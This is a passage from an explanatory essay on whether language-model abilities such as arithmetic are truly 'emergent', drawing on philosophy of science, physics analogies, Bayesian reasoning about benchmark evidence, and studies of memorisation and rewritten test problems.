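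A model's abilities can also come from its designers' knowledge. Roitblat's example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to learn the past tenses of English verbs. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued that its encoding of the sounds of words already solved most of the difficult parts of the problem. A reader commenting on Roitblat's essay replied that the encoding was reasonable, since children also learn verbs from speech. If Lachter and Bever were right, attributing the network's success to emergence would miss the real explanation. PaLM's designers may likewise have made arithmetic easier to learn by having the model split numbers into separate digits.

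### Older versions of the complaint

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud him. His answer renames the effect instead of explaining it, because a dormitive virtue is just a power to cause sleep.

In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (2024), Roitblat makes a similar point with electrical resistance. Physicists define the resistance of a wire as the voltage across it divided by the current through it, $R = V/I$, so resistance can't explain the voltage. An explanation has to describe electrons colliding with the atoms of the metal. Likewise, if "reasoning" just means scoring well on reasoning tests, it can't explain the scores.

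Unlike a dormitive virtue, resistance lets us predict new measurements from old ones, because in many materials it stays nearly constant. If 2 volts drive 0.5 amps through a wire, its resistance is 4 ohms, and 6 volts should drive 1.5 amps. A name for something unexplained can therefore still be useful. "Emergent" is much less useful for prediction. Calling arithmetic emergent in GPT-3 gave no way to predict that LaMDA would need about five times as many parameters for it.

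Philosophers had a related argument about chemistry. In 1925, C. D. Broad wrote that nothing known about oxygen on its own, or in compounds without hydrogen, gave any reason to expect it to combine with hydrogen. He treated such facts as emergent and thought people could learn them only by observation. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond.

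In "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim concluded that emergence is relative to a theory. On their definition, a characteristic of an object is emergent relative to a theory $T$, a way of dividing the object into parts, and a class $G$ of facts about those parts, if $T$ cannot be used to deduce the characteristic from $G$. Whether GPT-3's addition is emergent then depends on what goes into $T$ and $G$:

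- If $T$ is a scaling law and $G$ contains only the number of parameters and training tokens, nobody can deduce that the model adds. The ability is emergent.
- If $G$ contains the value and position of every parameter, and $T$ contains the rules by which the network multiplies and adds them, a computer can deduce the model's answer to every sum. The ability is not emergent.

The same ability of the same model can be emergent relative to one theory and not another. Calling it "emergent" without naming a theory is like saying that a house is to the left without saying of what. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore took emergence to reflect what people know at a given time, so something emergent today may not be emergent tomorrow. They also worried that treating emergence as a permanent mystery would discourage research.

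### Deleting the word

In "The Futility of Emergence" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, proposed testing the word "emergent" by deleting it or replacing it with "magical". The sentence "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" supports the same predictions after either change. Yudkowsky objected to treating the fact that something arises from something else as an explanation in itself. He accepted such statements when a real theory follows, as when physicists say that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime.

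*"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer*, an essay signed "cardboarddreams", applies the test to a review of emergence in psychology by McClelland, who also worked on the past-tense network. One of McClelland's sentences describes an "emergent tendency" to perceive letter patterns that fit English spelling, "without explicitly representing this knowledge in a system of rules". Here "emergent" is short for a real claim, that the network follows the patterns without containing any explicit spelling rules. The essay is right that removing the word changes little, but that is because the rest of the sentence already states this claim.

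The results for language models also depend on the sentence:

| Original sentence | Sentence after the test | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition is an emergent ability of GPT-3. | Three-digit addition is an ability of GPT-3. | The fact that smaller models could not do it |
| GPT-3's addition is an emergent product of its 175 billion parameters. | GPT-3's addition is a product of its 175 billion parameters. | Nothing about how the parameters produce it |
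| GPT-3 can add because the ability emerged at scale. | GPT-3 can add because it can add and smaller models cannot. | Nothing, and the circle is now visible |

The first sentence passes the test because Wei and colleagues defined the word by comparing large models with small ones. The third fails because, when that definition replaces the word, the supposed cause includes the fact it was meant to explain.

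Wei and colleagues mostly used "emergence" to describe observations that needed explaining. They admitted that good explanations for the pattern were scarce, and in a line that *Large Language Models and Emergence* quotes, they wrote that emergence "motivates future research on why such abilities are acquired". The miracle objection is therefore a good criticism of anyone who cites their paper as proof that scale explains reasoning, but not of the paper itself. Their choice of word did encourage that reading, because they traced their general definition to an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and physicists who call something emergent usually have a theory of how it arises.

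### What the word means in physics

McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not. His example is that a lump of gold is shiny but a single gold atom is not. Suddenness and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but he writes that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for it. Calling a property novel only describes it. Physicists go further by working out how the parts produce it.

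In "More Is Different" (1972), Anderson argued that even if physicists knew all the basic laws, they could not simply reconstruct the world from them. His first example was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and back some 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule has no fixed "up". A similar molecule with a heavier atom in place of the nitrogen flips only a tenth as fast, and a sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never turns inside out. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for a sugar and its mirror image, but a chemist has to know which of the two a sample contains. In this example, "more is different" refers to a known process that slows down in a known way as molecules get bigger and heavier.

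The Ising model of a magnet, which McKenzie calls an emblematic toy model, shows how a theory can also explain a threshold. Each atom points either up (+1) or down (−1), and $m$ is the average over all of them. Neighbouring atoms push each other to point the same way, while heat knocks them about at random. If each atom feels the average push of the others, then at temperature $T$:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{T_c}{T}\, m\right)$$

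The constant $T_c$ depends on how many neighbours each atom has and how strongly they push. Above $T_c$, the only solution is $m = 0$, so as many atoms point up as down and there is no magnet. Below $T_c$, two other solutions appear, one with most atoms pointing up and one with most pointing down. In the upward solution, $m$ is about 0.53 at 90% of $T_c$ and about 0.96 at 50%.

Using an average push is a simplification that puts $T_c$ too high for real magnets. Even so, the equation explains why there is a threshold, what determines its position, and how steeply magnetisation rises beyond it. Magnetisation is emergent, since no single atom is a magnet, but it still has an ordinary explanation. Nobody has an equation like this for GPT-3 that could be used to calculate the 13-billion-parameter threshold from facts about the network and its training text.

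The comparison between a jump in test scores and a phase change is also loose. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" on a chart's horizontal axis stands for billions of parameters or tokens that depend on one another.

The physics examples do answer the common objection that language models are "just" next-token predictors. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026) replies that its readers are "just" collections of atoms, and that people who dismiss AI this way are ignoring emergence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call the dismissal "Justaism" and argue that it needs further justification. They are right that simple parts don't rule out complex abilities. But a rock is also a collection of atoms, so the reply doesn't show which abilities a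 language model has.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the word another precise meaning in "Weak Emergence" (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but can be derived from them only by simulating the system step by step.

Conway's Game of Life, for example, takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. No one knows a formula that gives this result from the rules, so one has to run the steps to find it.

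Weak emergence doesn't depend on anyone being surprised. Bedau calls it a "purely formal notion" because a shorter derivation either exists or doesn't. He contrasts it with strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that do not follow from its parts even in principle. He found that idea "uncomfortably like magic". Roitblat's objection would refute any claim that a language model shows strong emergence. A model's ability to add gives no reason to make that claim, since its parameters and the rules of the network determine every answer.

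### Havlík's defence

Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of language models are emergent in the full sense used in physics and biology. He calls the definition of Wei and colleagues "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes only what the charts show. If people had only ever built large models, he writes, there would be no smaller models to compare them with, so no ability would count as emergent, yet the abilities would have the same causes. This is a good argument that the comparative definition is not about causes.

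Havlík's own account is about how networks work internally. The ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network rather than to any single artificial neuron. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but the network is nonlinear, so the combined effect of billions of neurons can't be inferred from their separate behaviour. He cautiously suggests that abilities are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, meaning that one has to train a network to find out what it will learn.

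Part of Havlík's evidence is a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect a network as much as choosing all the weights afresh. He compares this to the butterfly effect in weather. But training runs that start from different random weights usually end with almost the same loss, so a network's general performance can be stable even when its details are very sensitive to the starting point. The finding therefore gives little support to the view that abilities are unpredictable.

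A more serious difficulty is that his account applies equally to every network. The small GPT-3 models that could hardly add were also nonlinear systems of many simple neurons, so interaction among neurons can't explain why the largest model succeeded where they failed.

Havlík rejects the demand behind this complaint. He thinks anyone looking for one special kind of cause misunderstands emergence, which he regards as neither magical nor mechanical. He also doubts that a mechanistic explanation could make the concept unnecessary, since no one could deduce what the network does from a description of each neuron. He is right that a neuron-by-neuron description might be useless. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature instead of tracking every molecule, and people discovered the simple law relating these quantities long before they could connect it to molecules. But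 the law explains how a gas behaves, which calling pressure emergent does not do. Havlík makes a good case for studying networks as wholes, but he doesn't identify the laws that describe them at that level, which still have to be found.

### A stricter standard

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that before researchers call an ability emergent, they should find, at a minimum, a new, shorter description of the system that predicts its behaviour without the small details. For example, engineers who design a pipe use equations for the water's density, pressure and flow, and ignore its molecules. This standard does not require a sudden change.

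The paper lists five conditions and says that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold. The table's examples of a network learning to add are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible example in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components of the same kind produce a new internal organisation with a simpler description | A larger network develops a way of carrying that a smaller one lacks |
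| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly as one control variable changes | Carrying appears within a narrow range of sizes |
| Compression | The system builds a shorter representation and uses it | The network keeps a rule for columns of digits in place of a list of sums |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Separate signals for digits and carries combine to handle any sum |
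| Generalisation | What the system learned on one task works on different tasks | The same carrying procedure also serves multiplication |

Compression is the easiest of these to put in numbers, because Gwern's contrast between memorised sums and a procedure for adding is a case of it. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000. Each answer is at most 1,998 and fits in 11 bits, so listing them all takes 11 million bits. The schoolbook method needs only a table for one column, with 200 entries to cover ten possible digits on top, ten below, and a carry of 0 or 1. Each entry holds a digit (4 bits) and a new carry (1 bit), so the table takes 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to repeat the step for the next column. This is about eleven thousand times smaller than the list, and it works for numbers of any length. A network that used the table would have a short description that predicts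 its answers, but one that used the list would not, even if it got every three-digit sum right.

Language models also differ from gold or water in where their structure comes from. In what the paper calls "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, similar parts produce complex behaviour that nobody designed or trained them to produce. Quartz, for example, becomes electrically charged when squeezed because of how its atoms are arranged. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or an economy takes in a great deal of structure from its surroundings. Language models fall into this second category because training adjusts each parameter individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing.

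This distinction makes Roitblat's point about spontaneous generation more precise. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that the more information about the world the training text already contains, the weaker the case for emergence. In the extreme case, every detail of the text would correspond to some detail of the language model, which would have no simpler internal model. Its abilities would be real, but "trained" or "programmed" would describe them better than "emergent".

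They also argue against inferring emergence from a sudden jump in performance. A program can be useless until the programmer writes its last essential part, and then its performance jumps even though its organisation has not changed. The sharp rise in GPT-3's addition scores could in principle have a similar cause, with several necessary pieces improving until the last was in place.

The paper regards the evidence from language models as suggestive but incomplete. It accepts one image-recognition network as a case of emergent capability, because the network's internal encoding changed qualitatively at the same point as its performance. But it also cites a finding by Anthropic that even a model's simple responses can depend on a very large number of interacting causes, which is hard to reconcile with a short description.

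One could object that the standard confuses what a network does with what researchers know about it. A network may reorganise itself long before anyone discovers how. The paper allows for this, since it calls emergence unproven in most cases and does not rule it out. Its standard is also much stricter than ordinary usage, and researchers can report that large models do something small ones can't without adopting it.

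### Which uses survive

Writers can reasonably use "emergence" to describe a comparison between models, as Wei and colleagues usually do, although "absent in the smaller models tested, present in the larger ones" would be clearer. They can also use it in Bedau's sense, or in that of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, if they have evidence for the claim.

These last two senses are compatible, even though in one there is no shortcut and the other requires a short description. In the Game of Life, for example, a pattern of five cells called the glider reproduces its own shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. People had to run the game to discover this. Now they can predict that a glider with nothing in its way will have moved 100 squares diagonally after 400 steps, without working out any individual cells. To show that addition in a language model is like this, a researcher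 would have to find a similarly predictable pattern inside the network.

Roitblat's objection defeats the use of emergence as a cause, as in "the model reasons because reasoning emerged", and most uses of the word as a forecast. *"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer* distinguishes calling a property emergent after seeing it from predicting that an unseen property will emerge. A developer who expects a larger model to acquire a new skill needs a reason specific to that skill, such as a trend or a known mechanism. The earlier appearance of other skills is only weak support, because performance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks stayed flat across all the models that Wei and colleagues had. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell likewise say that no theory yet separates the tasks a model can master just by getting larger from those that need a change in its internal structure.

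The objection can't show that the abilities are absent. Molière's doctor explained nothing by saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue", but opium did put people to sleep. Researchers began to replace this phrase with a mechanism in 1973, three hundred years after the play, when they identified the receptors in the brain to which opiates such as morphine bind. Similarly, a language model may be able to reason even if everyone who says so can offer only the word "emergence" as an explanation. Whether it can is an empirical question, and most of the evidence so far consists of test scores.

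## Does passing a test show that the model has the ability?

Roitblat's other objection concerns the logic of using test scores as evidence. People credit language models with reasoning because the models pass benchmark tests, Roitblat complains, without asking how else a model might pass. He calls this affirming the consequent:

1. If a model can reason, it will pass this test.
2. It passes this test.
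3. Therefore it can reason.

Any argument of the form "if A then B; B; therefore A" is invalid, because B may be true for some other reason. *State of thought on GenAI* gives two examples. If robots from outer space killed Abraham Lincoln, then he is dead, but his being dead doesn't mean that robots killed him. If Jon stole the cookies, the cookie jar will be empty, but it will also be empty if someone else took them or if there were never any in it. The Lincoln argument is absurd because everyone knows how he died. The cookie jar is closer to the case of language models, because nobody saw how it came to be empty.

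Roitblat uses the objection against two inferences. The first is that if a model passes a test, it has the ability being tested. The second is that if scores rise with scale, scale is the cause, and he says that claims that scaling alone produces cognition rest on the same fallacy. The two inferences need separate answers because researchers can set a model's size but can't directly set whether it reasons.

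### Other ways to pass

In one well-known test, a model has to identify who "they" refers to in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". The answer is the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it is the demonstrators. The test's designers thought that answering correctly would take common sense. Roitblat suggests that a model might instead have simply learned to associate "feared" with councilmen and "advocated" with demonstrators. Ten models scored above 85% on WinoGrande, a later test of the same kind, but we can't tell from the scores how any of them reached its answers.

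He also describes the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. It could also use the fact that each domino covers one red and one black square. The missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining squares. Both methods give the right answer, so a test with only one board can't distinguish them. On a larger board, a computer using the first method would have to start its search again, while one using the second would have the answer at once.

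In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) make a related criticism of neuroscientists who use neural networks as models of the brain. These researchers often find that a network's internal activity correlates with brain scans and conclude that the network works as the brain does. If a network works as the brain does, the two should correlate, but the correlation doesn't show that the network works that way.

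Their example is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but studying the chip won't teach you how the clockwork runs. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Saying that GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers is like saying that a clock keeps time. It describes what the system does, and a large enough random sample of sums can support it, whatever goes on inside. Correct answers alone are poor evidence that GPT-3 adds by carrying digits, which is a claim about how it works, like saying that a clock is clockwork. Reasoning is harder to classify, because many people would deny that a system reasons if it got its answers from a list. Roitblat, who is one of them, insists that intelligence is not behaviour and that a theory of it must describe the processes between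 input and output.

### How much a pass is worth

The main reply to Roitblat is that scientists rarely argue deductively from evidence. Edmond Halley used Newton's physics to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. The argument "If Newton is right, the comet will return; it returned; therefore Newton is right" affirms the consequent, but the comet's return still justified astronomers in trusting Newton more. If Newton had been wrong, they would have had little reason to expect a comet on that schedule.

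Guest and Martin accept part of this. They don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they point out that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy. What matters is whether the rival explanations also predicted the result. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $A$ is the hypothesis that a model has the ability, $M$ the hypothesis that it relies on memorised text, and $T$ the observation that it passed, then:

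$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(M \mid T)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid M)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability and an 80% chance that it has only memorised text, which gives odds of 1 to 4. A model with the ability passes the test with probability 0.9. If the test has been on the web for years, a model that memorised text passes with probability 0.8, so a pass raises the odds to $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.28$, or a probability of about 22%. On a new test, a model that memorised text passes with probability only 0.1, so a pass raises the odds to $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.25$, or a probability of about 69%.

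| Test | Passes if it has the ability | Passes if it memorised text | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| New | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real model, and how much memorised text helps on a given benchmark is an empirical question. But they show where Roitblat is right, because a pass on the published test hardly changes the probability that the model has the ability. It would take 19 independent passes of that kind to change it as much as one pass on the new test. He goes too far when he says that benchmarks have "no value" for inferring a cause from its effect, since their value depends on the benchmark.

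The calculation can also include Roitblat's demand for extraordinary evidence, as lower prior odds. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, one pass on the new test leaves the probability below 1%, but four independent passes would raise it to 87%. People with very different priors can therefore reach similar probabilities, provided that the tests distinguish the hypotheses.

However, the calculation considers only two hypotheses. Guest and Martin warn that probabilistic arguments, like deductive ones, fail if their premises don't describe the world. Suppose the 80% assigned to memorised text is split into 60% for memorised text and 20% for a shortcut, such as the association between "feared" and councilmen. The shortcut works just as well on new sentences, so a model using it would also pass the new test with probability 0.9. After a pass, the probability of memorised text drops to 14%, while ability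 and the shortcut are equally likely at 43% each. They would stay equal however many more tests of this kind were run, so a researcher would need sentences in which the usual associations point to the wrong answer.

Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Guest and Martin observe that when a network calls an obvious picture of a panda a gibbon, researchers tend to say that it needs better training, not that it is unlike a human brain. These researchers count success as evidence but excuse failure. Giorgio Gilestro criticizes the opposite habit in *The Mimicry Trap*, a 2026 manuscript. Early language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and critics treated this as proof that the models understood nothing. But tokens don't display their letters, so a model might fail this test whatever its other abilities. The mistake is good evidence that the model was bad at counting letters,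 but weak evidence about anything else.

### Size as a cause

The inference that scale causes scores to rise is stronger, but two models can differ in several ways at once, even if they come from one company. According to Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor and about ten times as much data, so comparing the two can't show which increase mattered.

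The GPT-3 models avoid this problem because OpenAI varied their size and kept the amount of training text fixed. The comparison is therefore an intervention, in which the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the scores. The argument still infers a cause from an effect, but if better or more plentiful text were the cause, the models would have scored the same. Apart from the reservation about layers and training settings, the result supports the claim that enlarging the network raised the score.

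An intervention can support a causal claim long before anyone knows the mechanism. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. It was reasonable to conclude that citrus cures scurvy, but the trial didn't show which citrus fruits would work best, and nobody identified vitamin C until the twentieth century. Without knowing about the vitamin, the Royal Navy later replaced its lemons with limes, which contain much less of it, and men on its Arctic expedition of 1875 fell ill with scurvy. The claim that increasing a model's size enables it to add may be similarly limited. It holds for the GPT-3 models, but it doesn't explain what about the larger networks made the difference, or predict what an even larger one could do.

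Roitblat disputes the view that scaling alone will produce cognition. Proponents can't establish that view with experiments on addition in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

Scores that rise with model size also don't show that a model has learned the ability, because a larger network can memorise more text and could score higher for that reason alone. The GPT-3 experiment is good evidence that size affected the number of correct sums, but tests with new problems are still needed to show whether the larger model had learned to add or had only stored more answers.

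### What the paraphrase hypothesis rules out

Roitblat's default explanation, that a model is paraphrasing its training text, can rest on the same fallacy. The argument would be that a paraphrasing model passes published tests, this model passes them, and so it is paraphrasing. In the example above, passing the published test gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

Showing that a model could have passed a test without reasoning doesn't show that it did, either. Roitblat suggests that people could beat ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, by generating the likely patterns and labeling each with its rule. The model would then only have to report the labels. He is right that a high score might not prove reasoning, but he gives no evidence that any successful developer used this method.

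A similar problem arises in neuroscience. When people listen to simple four-word sentences at a steady pace, their brain activity follows the rhythm of the sentences as well as the words. Frank and Yang reproduced this pattern with a program that handled only words, and some readers concluded that the brain doesn't represent sentences either. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* points out that this doesn't follow, and that Frank and Yang didn't claim it. They showed only that the pattern can arise without sentence representations.

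The paraphrase hypothesis is testable only if it rules something out. On a narrow reading, a model can only reproduce passages from its training text with small changes, so it should fail on problems unlike anything in that text. On a broad reading, a model can use any pattern it has learned from language. *State of thought on GenAI* suggests this reading when it attributes all apparent intelligence to "learned language patterns". But the rule for carrying a one is also a pattern that a model could learn from written sums. A model that learned this rule and applied it to new numbers would be able to add, which is more than "paraphrasing" normally means.

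Roitblat does make a testable prediction. In February 2025, he wrote that current models could describe known solutions to "insight problems", which require seeing the problem in a new way, but could not solve any whose answer nobody knew. By May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Gilestro describes a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that worked through 700 open conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem collection. It produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians checked and found correct. The researchers also searched the agent's written reasoning for signs that it had inadvertently reproduced a published proof.

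Five out of 700 is a low success rate, but even one proof that nobody had written down is hard to explain under the narrow paraphrase hypothesis. Roitblat could reply that these were newer models, or that the problems could be solved with known methods and needed no real insight. To support the second reply, he would need a way to decide whether a problem requires insight before a model tries it. None of this shows how GPT-3 did arithmetic in 2020, because an ability in one model is no evidence that a much earlier model had it.

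Gilestro would ask Roitblat to name, in advance, the result that would change his mind. A test must be able to produce that result, and it must count equally for a person or an animal. Some critics can't meet these conditions. Gilestro's example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose earlier work defines intelligence as the processing of meaning and describes language models as processing only form. For someone who accepts both statements, no test result can make a difference. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives a related account, in which models generate text by probability and the result only resembles abductive reasoning. To make that account testable, Floridi and his colleagues would have to specify what a model that really reasoned abductively would do differently.

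People disagree in the same way about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Rapaport notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that some people accept that language models have passed the test but still deny that they are intelligent. This position is consistent for people who always thought the test was too easy, but harder to defend for those who thought passing would be convincing evidence of intelligence until a machine did it.

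### Occam's razor

Roitblat treats paraphrase as the default explanation because of Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than the evidence requires. The argument has some merit. Language models do memorise some of their training text, so explaining an answer by memorisation doesn't assume a new process. Memorisation is a sensible first guess for a famous exam question whose answer is widely available online.

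Gilestro uses the same razor against people who say that a model merely mimics intelligence. They must think that the model lacks some further property, such as "real understanding". If having this property would make no difference to anything a model does or to anything observable inside it, no evidence can bear on whether the model has it, and by the razor we should not posit it. This is a strong argument against an undefined essence, but it doesn't apply to Roitblat's memorisation hypothesis, which names a rival process and, at least on the narrow reading, predicts different scores on new problems.

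A better way to apply the razor is to count what each hypothesis requires for a particular task. Gilestro notes that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text took up at least 4,000 gigabytes. The model can't contain all that text word for word. But the list of a million sums, at 11 million bits, would take up only 1.4 megabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's size, so lack of space doesn't rule out that the model memorised them.

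A model would have to see nearly every three-digit sum to memorise them all, but it could learn the rule for carrying from far fewer examples. So if it answers most of these sums correctly and its training text contained only a small share of them, the simpler explanation is that it learned the rule. Occam's razor can support either explanation, depending on the task and the training text.

### "Just" a next-token predictor

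A simple training objective can produce a complex system, because many complicated skills can help to meet that objective. Some critics ignore the test results and argue from the model's training that it is just a next-token predictor, so it can't reason. Hussain and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly comparison. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, so one could call humans "just next-child producers", even though they can also do algebra.

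They concede that the cases differ. Our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than web text, and competition for food and mates may have encouraged thought in ways that predicting words does not. The comparison therefore doesn't show that next-token training produces reasoning, only that training a model "just" to predict the next token doesn't rule reasoning out.

Hussain and colleagues add that "only trained to predict the next token" is often false today. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers and on problems that a program can mark, though most of the data and compute still go into prediction. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on prediction alone, so a reply about its original emergent abilities has to distinguish between a network's training objective and what the network learns in meeting it.

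They also mention a third dismissal, that a model is just reproducing what it memorised. People who say this often don't show how much of the performance depends on memory or explain why using memory is incompatible with thinking, and they tend to forget that people also do better on reasoning tests after practice. Roitblat instead cites practice as a reason to question what a model's score shows. Twenty hours of preparation raises SAT scores by 115 points, according to the College Board, which runs the exam, and a language model has had access to far more practice material than any student could remember. If practice can raise a student's score without making the student any cleverer, it can also inflate a model's score. Neither side can tell from the score alone how much of it came from practice.

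## Could the scores come from more text, practice on the task or better use of the prompt?

Researchers have examined three other explanations for the jumps by changing the training or the test and seeing how the scores change. Larger models might have been trained on more text or on more questions like those in the test, or they might just make better use of the examples in the prompt.

### More text, or a better memory for it

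Roitblat objects that the amount of training text grew along with the number of parameters. A larger training set is more likely to contain any given known problem. He says that proponents of scaling never ruled out that their larger models were lightly paraphrasing their training text.

He is right about successive generations of models, and more text can even make up for fewer parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters performs about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion. Training the two took similar amounts of compute, so the smaller model must have been trained on several times as much text.

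But in most of the model families cited as evidence of emergence, the larger models were trained on no more text than the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues note that many developers, including those of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, used the same number of training examples for every size of model. More text therefore can't explain why only the larger GPT-3 models could add, or why only the largest PaLM succeeded on Word in Context.

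A stronger objection than Roitblat's is that larger models remember more of the same text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public dataset, so the researchers could choose passages they knew were in the training data. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and counted it as memorised if the model produced exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages memorised.

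A larger model might be better at guessing how a passage continues. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, and larger versions did no better. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, with 1.3 billion parameters, completed 40%, so most of its completions must have come from memory. These percentages are high because the researchers chose many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. They estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

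Memorization grew too gradually in these tests to match GPT-3's jump in addition. It rose 19 points with each tenfold increase in model size, which is less than 6 points per doubling. GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose 44 points when its size roughly doubled, from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters. This comparison is rough, because Carlini and colleagues averaged over passages that occur anywhere from a few times to hundreds of times in the training data. Memorization of passages that all occur equally often might improve more suddenly.

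Brown and colleagues had more direct evidence about GPT-3. They searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The largest model answered about 1,600 correctly. The search may have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns or spreadsheets, but it would have had to miss nearly 1,600 for memory to explain the score. The model much more likely worked out most of its answers, which would also explain why so many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one.

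### Fresh and rewritten problems

Memorization is a more plausible explanation for scores on published exam questions, but most companies don't let outsiders search their training text. Researchers instead test models on new or altered problems, because a score that depends on remembered answers should fall sharply when the numbers in a problem change.

*Line Goes Up?* (James Fodor, 2025) collects several such results. On a set of science questions called SciEval, GPT-4 scored 65% on published physics questions but only 26% on new ones generated by a program, though the generated questions may also have been harder.

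GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. The changes lowered accuracy by only 1 to 9 percentage points. A model that had simply memorised the answers would have got almost every altered problem wrong. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on GSM1k, but the leading models did about as well as on GSM8K. Memorised answers therefore seem to have inflated some GSM8K scores, but they don't seem to explain most of what the models could do.

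Irrelevant information lowered accuracy much more than new numbers did. Adding a remark that seemed important but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65 points. The drop was 17 points even for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which was trained to write out a long series of steps before answering. Memorised answers don't explain this, because the models could handle altered numbers. A more likely explanation is that they had learned a method that suits ordinary school problems, where pupils usually need every number they are given.

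In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler problem: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. They tried four pairs of numbers with several styles of prompt, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other leading models of 2024 stayed below 40%, and many never got it right.

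Scores varied widely around the average. GPT-4 was nearly always right with one pair of numbers and nearly always wrong with another, although the solution to both is to add one to the number of Alice's sisters. The models did well when Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The number of girls is also the answer to the original question, so the models could read the problem and do the sum, but they couldn't reliably recognise that this was the sum they needed.

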